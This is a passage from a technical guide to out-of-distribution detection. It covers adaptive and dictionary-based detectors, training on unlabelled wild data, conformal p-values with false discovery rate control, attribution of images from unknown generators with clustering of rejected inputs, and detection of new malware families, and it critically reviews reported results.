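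### Detectors without a single OOD centre

A dictionary of examples can hold OOD inputs that don't resemble one another. *OODD*, a 2025 method, stores representative features of suspected OOD inputs in a priority queue, which ranks its entries so that better examples can replace weaker ones. A new input can be compared with individual entries, so the dictionary can represent two opposite sources without averaging them. Until real examples arrive, OODD uses outliers generated from ID data. Its ID entries come from the training set and don't change.

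The DART paper tests the method on corrupted images with a ResNet-50, one source at a time. It also tests RTL, a 2024 method that fits a linear relation between features and an existing detector's scores in each batch, then uses that relation to correct the scores.

| Corrupted OOD source | Softmax | RTL | OODD | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 55.60 | 57.85 | 71.60 | 58.78 |
| Places | 63.17 | 71.71 | 82.98 | 99.34 |
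| SUN | 65.27 | 74.47 | 86.60 | 99.59 |
| iNaturalist | 69.62 | 78.47 | 93.69 | 99.61 |
| Textures | 54.85 | 59.14 | 86.52 | 79.75 |
| Average | 61.70 | 68.33 | 84.28 | 87.41 |

DART has the better average, but OODD is better on the two sources where DART does worst, and its worst result is 13 points higher. That makes OODD attractive for mixed unknowns, but these tests don't mix sources, so they don't confirm the dictionary's expected advantage on mixtures. If the queue favours the most extreme inputs, a common and very unfamiliar source could also push out the few entries from a source that looks more like ID data. Logging which sources occupy the queue during a labelled test would show whether this happens.

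In the two-source tests, RTL's AUROC stayed within 0.13 points of the RegNetY's single-source average on all three pairs, perhaps because RTL builds on a score that already responds to both sources. But RTL was slightly worse than plain softmax on every pair, so its stability is of little use there.

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* extends the dictionary idea to graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds. Its method, BaCa, updates two dictionaries as data arrive and blends test samples to produce examples near the boundary.

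Another option is to adapt only the description of the known classes, as *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* does for models trained on images and text. Such detectors usually represent each class by the features of its name, which differ from the features of its pictures. The method instead learns a visual prototype for each known class from the unlabelled stream, weighting images by the model's own class probabilities. It doesn't average the OOD data, so it avoids the problem of several sources pulling that average back towards the ID data. But a new species that closely resembles foxes could still shift the fox prototype.

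A developer could also give DART several OOD prototypes and use the distance to the nearest one. This would prevent directions from cancelling, but the developer would have to divide the suspected OOD inputs into groups, a problem that also arises when grouping rejected inputs for review. Wrong provisional labels would remain a problem.

### Train on an unlabelled mixture

Instead of adjusting a score batch by batch, developers can collect unlabelled inputs for a while and train on them. Researchers call such a collection wild data. WOODS, which Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, treats it as a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. If π is the OOD share and source s supplies a fraction wₛ of it, the mixture is

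P_wild = (1 − π) · P_ID + π · Σₛ wₛ · Pₛ

WOODS trains the detector to accept as few unlabelled inputs as possible. To keep it from rejecting everything, WOODS limits the share of labelled ID inputs it may wrongly reject and requires it to classify those inputs accurately.

Dividing the mixture's density by the ID density shows why this can work without OOD labels:

p_wild(x) / p_ID(x) = 1 − π + π · Σₛ wₛ · pₛ(x) / p_ID(x)

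A model trained to tell wild inputs from ID ones can learn to rank inputs by this ratio, which is high wherever any source is much more likely than ID data. Every term in the sum is positive, so one source can't cancel out another. The model has to be flexible enough, though, because a linear rule can't separate ID data from OOD sources that lie on both sides of it.

Rare sources remain difficult to detect. Suppose an image is 100 times as likely under one new source as under the ID data, and impossible under the others. With π = 0.1, the ratio is 10.9 if that source supplies all the OOD inputs. If it supplies only 1% of them, the ratio is 1.0, close to the 0.9 for an image that no new source could produce. In that case, a collection of 10,000 wild images would contain about ten from that source.

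*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents a successor called SAL, which first picks out the wild inputs that are probably OOD, then trains a classifier to separate them from labelled ID data. For each wild input, SAL computes how training on it would change the network's weights and subtracts the average change for ID data. It then finds the direction in which these differences are largest and squares each input's component along it, so sources in opposite directions both get high values. A smaller source at right angles to the main direction could still be missed, which is a reason to try more than one direction, as Du does in an additional experiment.

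The usual test of these methods is lenient because the wild data contain ID images and images from one OOD dataset, and the test uses other images from that OOD dataset. Like Lee and Kang's "within" fit, it is fair only for a source that has already arrived and will keep arriving. Du reports results on unseen OOD datasets separately, as an extra test.

### Attribute generated images with unlabelled data

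A later experiment uses wild data that contains many sources at once. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) train a detector to decide whether the image generator DALL·E 3 made a picture. Images from DALL·E 3 are the known class, and real photographs and images from all other generators count as unfamiliar. A linear classifier takes 768 features from CLIP and outputs the probability that the picture is not from DALL·E 3.

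The labelled data contained only 200 images from DALL·E 3 and 67 from each of three other generators (Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion). The method is meant for unlabelled images from the web, but the researchers simulated these with 67 images from each of 14 sources, 938 in all. The sources included real photographs, DALL·E 3, the other three labelled generators and several more.

Training pushes every wild image towards "not DALL·E 3", although about 7% of them are. A constraint limits the damage:

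minimise (1/m) · Σᵢ L(x̃ᵢ, not DALL·E 3)

subject to (1/n) · Σⱼ L(xⱼ, yⱼ) ≤ 2 · L₀

Here L is the classification loss, the x̃ᵢ are the m wild images, the xⱼ are the n labelled images, with labels yⱼ, and L₀ is the labelled loss before the wild data are added. In practice, the researchers minimise a weighted sum of the two losses and adjust the weight to keep the labelled loss near its limit. They also tried pseudo-labelling, in which the classifier labels the wild images for which its confidence is at least 90% and is then trained on them.

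| DALL·E 3 against | Labelled data only | Pseudo-labelling | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 92.52 | 93.40 | 93.61 |
| Firefly | 92.59 | 93.78 | 94.23 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 86.19 | 89.30 | 90.33 |
| Wukong | 99.57 | 99.66 | 99.32 |

Constrained training raised the average for the three hard generators (the first three rows) from 90.43 to 92.72, which removed about a quarter of the wrongly ordered pairs, but it lowered the Wukong score by 0.25 points. Pseudo-labelling achieved about three quarters of the gain with no loss on Wukong, so most of the benefit comes from having the wild images rather than from the constraint.

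The three hard generators that Thieu and colleagues call unseen were all in the wild data and together supplied 21% of it. The table therefore shows that a detector can learn about new generators from unlabelled examples, even when they are mixed with a dozen other sources, but not that it would recognise a generator released the following month. The researchers expect smaller gains when the wild data lack difficult sources.

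The gains persisted in tests where DALL·E 3 supplied about half of the wild images, and in tests where the labelled set grew to thousands of images per generator. Letting the labelled loss rise to three times its original value helped more on the hard generators but reduced accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

The improvement is modest compared with DART, but the method is less risky for mixed sources. Labelled examples limit how much the classifier can change during training. Its scoring function is then fixed, so developers can test it on each source before using it.

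### Checks before letting a detector adapt

These checks require replaying a stored, labelled stream in batches of the same size and order as in service, with the labels hidden from the detector.

1. Increase the number of OOD sources per batch from one to the largest number you expect, keeping the ID share constant. Run a fixed score on the same inputs and find where the adaptive detector falls below it. If that happens at a number of sources the system could plausibly meet, use the fixed score or split the stream by camera or site.

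2. Look at the provisional labels. For each source, record the share of inputs that the detector treats as ID. A source that it mostly labels as ID is being averaged into the description of known data, and the overall AUROC may not reveal this until later.

3. Replay the real ID share, even if that means one unfamiliar image in a hundred. Include a long run with none at all, followed by a new source, because the prototypes or dictionary may have drifted in the meantime.

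4. Change the order of the sources, and bring one back after a long absence. A detector that has forgotten it will accept its first images again. Count the errors made during the first few batches after each change, since an average over the whole stream hides them.

5. Save every image at the same size and in the same format. If the advantage over the fixed score disappears, the detector had adapted to the files.

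6. If the method trains on wild data, leave one source out of that data and test on it. Report this result separately from the results on sources that were present.

7. Prepare a way back. Keep the fixed score running beside the adaptive one, store earlier prototypes or weights, and regularly score a small labelled set of recent ID images. Stop adapting and restore the last good state if those images begin to look unfamiliar, or if the ID and OOD prototypes move close together.

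## Set the rejection threshold and group what was rejected

Every detector needs a threshold, including the fixed score that runs as a fallback beside an adaptive score. A threshold tuned on collected OOD examples suits the sources those examples came from. A threshold set using only ID data fixes the share of known inputs that the system wrongly rejects, regardless of which unknown sources appear.

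### Turn the score into a p-value

Set aside n ID inputs that neither the classifier nor the detector has trained on, and compute their scores s₁ to sₙ. These are the calibration data. A new input with score s then gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, apply this formula to particle collisions, but it works for any score. If a system rejects inputs with p ≤ α, it wrongly rejects, on average, at most a fraction α of ID inputs.

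The four highest scores among the 20 known photographs from the first worked example are 0.70, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. A new photograph that scores 0.60 has one calibration score above it, so p = 2/21 = 0.095. One that scores 0.75 has none, so p = 1/21 = 0.048. With α = 5%, the system rejects only photographs that score above 0.70, including five of the ten unfamiliar ones. Seven of the ten scored above the earlier threshold of 0.45, but a 5% false-alarm rate on the 20 photographs used to set that threshold doesn't guarantee 5% on new ones. Rejecting everything above the second-highest calibration score would wrongly reject 2 in 21 new ID photographs on average, or 9.5%.

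The guarantee requires the new ID input and the calibration data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on the unknown sources.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With α = 5%, the rate lies between 2% and 9% for nine in ten sets of 99 calibration photographs, and between 3.9% and 6.2% for nine in ten sets of 999. The paper also adjusts the p-values so that they are valid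 for at least 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector misses more outliers.

### Most alarms are false when unknowns are rare

Suppose the wildlife census receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 (1%) are unfamiliar. Half of these come from source A and half from source B in the earlier example with normally distributed scores. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 91% of A and 13% of B, or about 52 of the 100. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 known photographs, which is 495 false alarms. Only about 9.5% of the rejected photographs are therefore unfamiliar.

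Calibration sets the expected number of false alarms at 495, but it does not guarantee the 52 detections. Precision would be 16% if all 100 unfamiliar photographs came from A and 2.5% if they all came from B.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the rejected inputs, counted as zero when there are none. For m inputs and a target rate q:

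1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i · q/m.
3. Reject the inputs with the i smallest p-values.

For example, ten photographs have p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.034, 0.036, 0.21 and five larger ones. With q = 10%, the limits rise from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01. The fourth p-value is the largest one below its limit, so the procedure rejects the first four photographs, even though the third p-value is above its limit. Magesh and colleagues used a similar rule to combine several p-values for one input, whereas here each p-value belongs to a different input.

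The next table gives expected results for the census, assuming a very large calibration set.

| Rule | Caught from A (of 50) | Caught from B (of 50) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-alarm rate | 46 | 6 | 495 | 9.5% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 37 | 2 | 99 | 28% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 10% | 13 | 0 | 1.5 | 90% |

Benjamini-Hochberg makes the list of rejected photographs short and mostly correct, but it misses nearly three quarters of A and almost all of B. Its threshold also depends on the batch. If all 100 unfamiliar photographs came from A, it would catch 36% of them instead of 27%. If a batch contained no unfamiliar photographs, the chance of it rejecting at least one photograph would be at most 10%.

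With n calibration photographs, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the procedure needs many of them. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this limit can prevent every rejection, however extreme the scores are. With 2,000 calibration photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005. In the census, at least 50 photographs must have that p-value before Benjamini-Hochberg can reject them. Typically only about 20 would score higher than every calibration photograph and so receive it, which means Benjamini-Hochberg would usually reject nothing.

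All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, treats this dependence as the main difficulty in this kind of test. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate, because the shared data make the p-values tend to rise and fall together. Their proof requires the ID inputs to be independent of one another, so a burst of 30 pictures of one fox should count as a single input. Other procedures can fail. For example, Fisher's test, which checks whether a batch contains any outliers at all, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs and both sets are large.

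### Drift in the known data breaks the guarantee

If the foxes grow winter coats after calibration, their new photographs may score higher than the calibration photographs, and the two sets are no longer exchangeable. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, scaling the known inputs' scores by 25% raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%. The same increase would add 495 false alarms to the census.

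A shift in the known scores can affect Benjamini-Hochberg more than the fixed rule because Benjamini-Hochberg relies on the most extreme scores. If all known scores in the census rose by 0.3 standard deviations, the fixed rule's false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 8.9%. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the share of rejections that are false alarms would rise from 10% to about 29%.

Developers can check for drift by computing p-values for recent photographs that a person has confirmed as known. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and too many small ones mean too many false alarms. Developers need to repeat the check for each camera and for day and night, because errors in different groups can cancel out. When Araz and Spannowsky pooled calibration data from six groups, the p-values looked valid overall, but the group averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, when each should have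 been 0.5.

Calibrating each group separately fixes this, provided that the developers choose the groups before looking at the scores and have enough photographs in each. If only the mix of known inputs has changed, they can instead weight the calibration data:

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs with sᵢ ≥ s) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs)

The weight w(x) is the frequency of inputs like x among the known data now, divided by their frequency at calibration. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration photographs show night scenes, and night scenes now make up half of the known photographs. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 10, and each day photograph gets about 0.53. The smallest possible p-value for a new night photograph is 10/1,010, or about 0.01, which is about ten times the smallest possible without weights.

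Estimating the weights from unlabelled incoming data carries another risk, because those data include the unknown sources. If a new species resembles foxes, its photographs may be counted as extra foxes, which would give fox photographs more weight and make the new species look more ordinary. Araz and Spannowsky also warn that estimated weights can absorb part of the signal a search is meant to find.

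Weighting also removes the general guarantee that Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target. Lim (2026) proved this in *Almost Controlled*, although earlier experiments had suggested that the procedure remained safe. In one counterexample with 80 calibration inputs, eight test inputs and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is 11.4%. This case is extreme, since the largest weight is 137 times the smallest. Lim also derives a lower setting for q that restores the guarantee.

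A few unfamiliar images in the calibration set usually do less harm. If they score high, they raise the threshold, which makes false alarms rarer. In another simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination reduced the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%, but the detector also missed more unfamiliar inputs.

### Recognise that an image comes from an unknown generator

An attribution system identifies the generator that made an image, and it needs a way to reject images from unseen generators. Thieu and colleagues improved attribution with unlabelled web images, but a system can also start with only labelled images from known generators.

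In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) cut each image into 64-by-64-pixel patches, classified each patch with a small network and averaged the results. They randomly split 27 generators into 17 known and 10 unseen ones, five times. The network identified the known generators correctly 95.8% of the time. When its confidence was used to reject images from unseen generators, the average area under the OSCR curve was 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.037 across the splits, and the AUROC was 0.896.

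The results for single generators vary much more. The threshold in this table accepts 95% of images from known generators.

| Unseen generator | Images rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 41% |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% |
| SDXL ToR | 8% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Juggernaut and ToR are fine-tuned variants of SDXL. Images from such variants carry most of the traces that the original model leaves, so the network confidently assigns them to a known relative. Relatedness doesn't explain every failure, because DALL·E 3 has no close relative in the list of 27, yet the system rejected a smaller share of its images than of images from known generators. Averaged over all the draws, the system rejected only 52% of images from unseen generators. Some of the figures for single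 generators come from one or two draws.

Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, trained a network to place images from the same generator close together and images from different generators far apart. The area under its OSCR curve averaged 0.851 over four splits, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Three splits scored between 0.865 and 0.874, and the weakest scored 0.794. The two methods differ by 0.024, which is less than either standard deviation, and they used different benchmarks, so these results don't show which is better.

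The 2025 paper's average AUROC of 0.961 is harder to interpret. If one score produces both measures, the area under the OSCR curve can't be lower than AUROC minus the error rate on known classes. On the second split, the area should therefore be at least 0.9648 − 0.0033 = 0.9615, but the paper reports 0.8646. Its AUROC and OSCR figures must come from different scores or calculations, so the AUROC isn't safe to compare with that of Livne and colleagues.

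### Why one "unknown" label is often not enough

Álvarez Urueña and colleagues put all unseen generators into one "unknown" class, which they acknowledge makes the task much easier. When the task was instead to name each unseen generator from 150 labelled examples, their best network had an F1 score of 52.3%, compared with 97.3% for generators it had trained on.

A single label for all rejected images is enough if the system only has to withhold an answer. It is less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether 500 suspicious faces came from one new generator or ten. In the census, images of a new species should go to a biologist, and images from a camera with a cracked lens to a technician. Grouping the rejected images also saves labelling work, because a person can name a whole group after looking at a few of its images. The group can then be used to train the classifier to recognise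 a new class.

### Reject first, then cluster

Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026), in *Face-trace*, sort synthetic faces in this way. Their data contain 1,000 faces from each of 20 generators, ten of them known and ten unknown. The system works in four steps:

1. I-JEPA, a pretrained network that learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of images, turns each face into a feature vector. A small classifier then assigns it to one of the ten known generators.
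2. The system rejects a face if its energy score exceeds a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on known generators.
3. For each rejected face, it combines the classifier's features with "forensic self-descriptors", which are measurements of the fine traces left by image generation.
4. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups the rejected faces.

HDBSCAN groups points that lie in dense regions separated by sparser ones, and labels scattered points as noise. The developer sets the minimum cluster size, here 90 faces, but not the number of clusters. The number of clusters HDBSCAN finds is the estimate of how many new generators there are.

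The classifier was 96.73% accurate on known generators. The threshold wrongly rejected 5.5% of faces from known generators, close to the intended 5%, but it caught only 47.97% of faces from unknown ones. HDBSCAN then found ten clusters with a purity of 87.74%, meaning that this share of the clustered faces came from the most common generator in their cluster. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for a perfect match with the true generators and about 0 for random groups, was 0.81. Normalised mutual information, which also measures agreement and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.90. All three measures exclude the faces that HDBSCAN treated as noise.

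Ten is the right number of generators, but only because two errors cancelled. HDBSCAN split DALL·E 1 into two clusters and merged Nvidia Sana PAG with Tencent Hunyuan. The count also depends on the settings, as Infantino and colleagues found when they clustered all the unknown faces without rejecting any first:

| Smallest permitted cluster | Clusters found | ARI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 0.46 | 60% |
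| 60 | 8 | 0.65 | 76% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.79 | 86% |
| 120 | 11 | 0.80 | 91% |

A larger minimum size probably gave more clusters because they changed two other settings at the same time, including the distance within which HDBSCAN merges clusters. They also justify the default setting of 90 by its results on these ten generators, so the correct count isn't a blind estimate.

A plausible number of clusters doesn't guarantee that the samples are grouped well. After three random edits to each face, such as cropping, blurring or compression, HDBSCAN still produced nine clusters, but the ARI was 0.15 and purity was 28.83%.

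Livne and colleagues clustered images from their ten unseen generators, again without a rejection step. Across five draws, HDBSCAN found five to nine clusters per draw, with an average ARI of 0.54. When it merged generators, they were mostly from the same family, so a fine-tuned variant that is hard to reject is often hard to separate too. The paper reports a purity of 0.98 for a draw with seven clusters and no noise. With ten equally common generators, seven clusters can't have a purity above 0.70 by the usual definition, so this figure probably measures something else.

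The choice of features greatly affected the ARI in *Face-trace*. With all the unknown faces and no rejection step, raw I-JEPA features gave an ARI of 0.18, the forensic descriptors alone gave 0.66, and the descriptors combined with the classifier's features gave 0.87. The third row of the table gives 0.79 for what appear to be the same settings as the 0.87 result, so differences of about 0.08 may not mean much.

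### How rejection errors spoil the clusters

A face that the system wrongly accepts never reaches the clustering step. In *Face-trace*, this happened to 52% of the unknown faces, so the purity of 87.74% applies to fewer than half of them. Wrong acceptances can also leave a whole source without a cluster. Livne and colleagues found that a detector rejected only 3% of DALL·E 3's images. At that rate, 1,000 images from a generator leave about 30 to cluster, which is too few for a minimum cluster size of 90. Lowering the minimum may change the other clusters.

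Wrongly rejected known inputs can cause the opposite problem by forming clusters that look like new sources. The *Face-trace* test had far more unknown faces than known ones. If its pool came from all 10,000 unknown faces and the 3,000 known test faces, about 97% of the rejected faces were unknown. But in the census example, 495 of the 547 rejected photographs show known species. With a minimum cluster size of 90, the largest cluster might be foxes photographed at night, while source A, with 46 rejected photographs, would be too small to form a cluster.

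Benjamini-Hochberg would remove most of the false alarms but leave only 13 photographs from A in each batch of 10,000. Collecting 90 photographs from A would take about seven batches, compared with two at the 5% false-alarm rate. A developer has to choose between waiting longer and sorting through more known photographs.

Infantino and colleagues also tested a version that collects rejected faces over time. It compares each new rejected face with the existing clusters and stores the face if none is close enough. Once it has stored 700 faces, HDBSCAN looks for new clusters and keeps those that are compact and have at least 300 members. Starting from seven generators, the system found the other three, and the clusters had a final purity of 99.23%. Only 5.49% of the wrongly rejected faces from known sources joined a cluster. The size requirement limits contamination but delays discovery. If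 the system rejects 48% of a new generator's faces, about 625 must arrive before it has rejected 300. With other sets of starting generators, it found all three new ones in one test, two of three in another and three of four in a third.

Developers can measure these errors by adding labelled images from several held-out sources to a realistic stream of known inputs. They can count how many images from each source the system rejects, how many it assigns to a cluster, and how many clusters consist mainly of known inputs. Repeating the test with different clustering settings shows how far to trust the estimated number of sources.

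### Generalised category discovery

In generalised category discovery, a system receives labelled examples of known classes and an unlabelled set that may contain both known and new classes. It has to assign each unlabelled input to a known class or a new group. The older problem of novel category discovery assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class, which isn't true when the rejected inputs include false alarms, because those belong to known classes.

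Methods for the general problem usually learn from the labelled and unlabelled data together. They don't need a rejection threshold, so they can still group an unknown image that a threshold would have accepted as known. However, they need the unlabelled images during training, and some also need the total number of classes in advance.

Infantino and colleagues adapted two such methods, SimGCD and ProtoGCD, to their face images. Both trained on images from the unknown generators and were given the total number of classes, but their ARIs were 0.75 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 for *Face-trace*. The forensic descriptors may account for much of this difference. A third method, which had neither advantage and assigns each image as it arrives, split the images from the ten unknown generators into 214 groups.

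## Apply the steps to malware and network attacks from many new families

Security teams often meet new sources. Malware families are groups of malicious programs that share code or behaviour, and many new families can appear within a month. Network attacks also fall into families, such as guessing passwords or flooding a server with requests. Most published tests on such data use one new family at a time, but a few use many at once.

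### How CADE finds new families

In 2021, Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, described a detector that runs beside an existing malware classifier and needs no examples of new families. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each sample to a few numbers and reconstructs the sample from them. For Android malware, it compresses 1,340 features to 7 numbers. The training loss also looks at pairs of samples:

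loss = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · mean of [(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²]

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and d is the distance between the two compressed samples in a pair. The label y is 0 if both come from the same family and 1 if they don't. The loss pulls samples of the same family together and pushes samples of different families apart until they are m apart. With the paper's value of m = 10, a pair from different families at distance 4 adds 36 to the second mean, and a pair at distance 10 or more adds nothing.

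CADE then averages the compressed training samples of each family i to get its centre. Some families are more spread out than others, so each one gets its own threshold. If dᵢⱼ is the distance of training sample j from the centre, and d̃ᵢ is the median of these distances, the spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MADᵢ = 1.4826 · medianⱼ |dᵢⱼ − d̃ᵢ|

A new sample at distance dᵢ from each centre gets

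A = minᵢ |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ

CADE flags a sample as coming from a new family if its score A is above 3.5, which means the sample is an outlier for every known family.

Suppose a compact family has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.3, and a loose one has a median distance of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.75. Their distance limits are 2.05 and 4.63. A sample at distance 3 from the compact family's centre and 5 from the loose family's centre is outside both limits, so CADE flags it.

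Analysts then get a list of flagged samples, sorted by distance to the nearest centre, farthest first. The ranking ignores how spread out each family is. For example, a sample 4.7 from the loose centre and 9 from the compact one is barely outside the loose family. It still ranks above the first sample, which is only 3 from its nearest centre. Unusual members of a loose known family can therefore rank above a new family that lies close to a compact one.

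### One new family at a time

The Android test used 3,317 samples from eight families in the Drebin dataset. In each run, Yang and colleagues left one family out of training, trained on the oldest 80% of the other samples, and tested on the newest 20% plus the whole left-out family.

CADE's F1 averaged 0.96 over the eight runs. Transcend, an earlier method based on p-values, averaged 0.80, and an autoencoder without the pair term averaged 0.72. According to the supplement to *CADE*, ranking samples by the classifier's softmax probability gave 0.91, so the simplest score did better than both Transcend and the autoencoder.

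On network traffic with three attack families, CADE again averaged an F1 of 0.96, while softmax fell to 0.56 and Transcend to 0.65. Transcend's recall there was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47. A method that caught everything from two families and nothing from the third would get the same figures. Reducing CADE's λ setting from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered its F1 on this traffic from 0.96 to 0.67, again with a standard deviation of 0.47.

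For these F1 scores, the researchers simulated an analyst working down the ranked list, and *CADE* reports the highest F1 reached at any point, not the F1 at a threshold set in advance. A real analyst doesn't know the true labels, so can't tell where that point is. These scores therefore measure how good the ranking is and give an optimistic estimate of the detector's accuracy in use.

### More than 150 new families at once

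Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on 20,613 Windows malware samples from a security company. They trained on the largest 5, 10 or 15 families from August 2019 to early January 2020, and tested on all families from the following month.

| Known families | New families | Precision | Recall | F1 | New families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 |
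| 15 | 155 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 |

F1 was as high with 165 new families at once as in the Android runs with one new family, so a detector can still work when many new families appear together. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of families, because the operating system, the features and the known families all differ.

Within the table, F1 falls as families move from the unknown side to the known side, leaving fewer new families. Openness falls from 76% to 60% over the same rows, which would suggest that F1 should rise. The loss of ten large and possibly easy families from the unknown side can't fully explain the drop either. CADE missed 4 new families in the first row and 15 in the last, and all 15 were also new in the first row. At least 11 of them were therefore detected when fewer families were known and missed when more were.

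The researchers attribute the drop to false alarms. With more known families, they saw more new variants of those families, and some of these variants were further from the training data than the new families were. The table seems at first to contradict this explanation, because precision barely changes while recall drops from 0.98 to 0.80.

The way they chose the stopping point can reconcile the two. Suppose the last test had 1,000 samples from new families, and the analyst inspects about 840 samples, finds 800 of the 1,000 and stops. Since no later stopping point gives a higher F1, finding the other 200 would have meant inspecting at least 460 more samples, at least 260 of them from known families. Variants of known families further down the list would reduce recall, because the best F1 comes from stopping before reaching them.

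The figures would be the same if the missing 200 lay inside known families and CADE therefore never flagged them. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but recall at a fixed false-alarm rate would help to tell. One of the Android runs supports the researchers' account. When the family FakeInstaller was new, precision at full recall was only 82%, and many of the false alarms were later variants of two known families that had few early samples to train on.

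### Change only the number of new families

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) ran a more direct comparison in *ADAPT*. Their method retrains a malware classifier every month on its own confident predictions. They trained the classifier to recognize ten Windows malware families and harmless programs, and each month they tested it on the most frequent families missing from its training data.

| New families each month | AUROC | New samples labelled harmless |
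|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.706 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 0.713 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.713 | 6.6% |

Quadrupling the number of new families barely changed AUROC. The added families are rarer than the first five, so they have limited weight in the pooled figure, and a failure on several of them could go unnoticed. An AUROC of 0.71 is also poor for any number of families. The classifier still gave more than 90% of the new samples a malware label, which is good enough for blocking them, though the wrong family name could mislead an investigator.

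### F1 follows the size of the family

*Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025) repeated the eight Android runs and got much lower scores for CADE. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a detector that flags every sample.

| New family | Known samples | New samples | F1, CADE | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
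| FakeInstaller | 478 | 925 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DroidKungFu | 529 | 667 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Plankton | 538 | 625 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GingerMaster | 595 | 339 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| BaseBridge | 597 | 330 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Iconosys | 632 | 152 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Kmin | 633 | 147 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| FakeDoc | 636 | 132 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

CADE's F1 is far lower on FakeDoc than on FakeInstaller, mostly because the families differ in size. A detector that caught every new sample and wrongly flagged two thirds of the known ones would have an F1 of 0.38 on FakeDoc and 0.85 on FakeInstaller. If CADE caught every new sample, its false-alarm rate was between 63% and 77% in seven of the eight runs.

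The original paper reported a best F1 of 0.98 on Iconosys, compared with 0.42 here. The 2025 study describes CADE as using its MAD threshold, so the difference in stopping point probably explains much of the gap, though implementation differences may also contribute.

The study's own detector replaces pairs with triplets. For a sample a, another sample p from the same family and a sample n from a different family, the triplet loss is

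max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

where D is the squared distance between compressed samples and α is a margin. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then looks for subgroups within each known family, and each subgroup gets its own centre and threshold. This raised average F1 on the Android data from 0.62 to 0.81.

On a Windows dataset, the new detector's F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The lowest score was for the sfone family, which made up 59% of its test set. Flagging every sample would have scored 0.74, so family size can't explain the low score. The detector must have missed at least 42% of the sfone samples, however many false alarms it raised. Guldemir and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one unknown family at a time, although several can appear together in practice.

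### A new family that resembles known ones

In *FARM* (2026), Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón extended the triplet method and tested it on Windows malware collected between 2012 and 2022. They trained on eight families and tested on eight others, with 500 samples from each. FARM flagged 84% of the 4,000 new samples. It flagged between 83% and 100% of the samples in seven families but only 20% in vobfus, which accounts for 402 of the 634 missed samples.

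Vobfus often installs other malware, including fareit and zbot, which were both among the known families. When the researchers retrained the model without one of the two, vobfus samples still lay close to the other. They formed a separate group only when the researchers left out both. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the features, not from new detection rates, but it is consistent with the low detection rate for vobfus.

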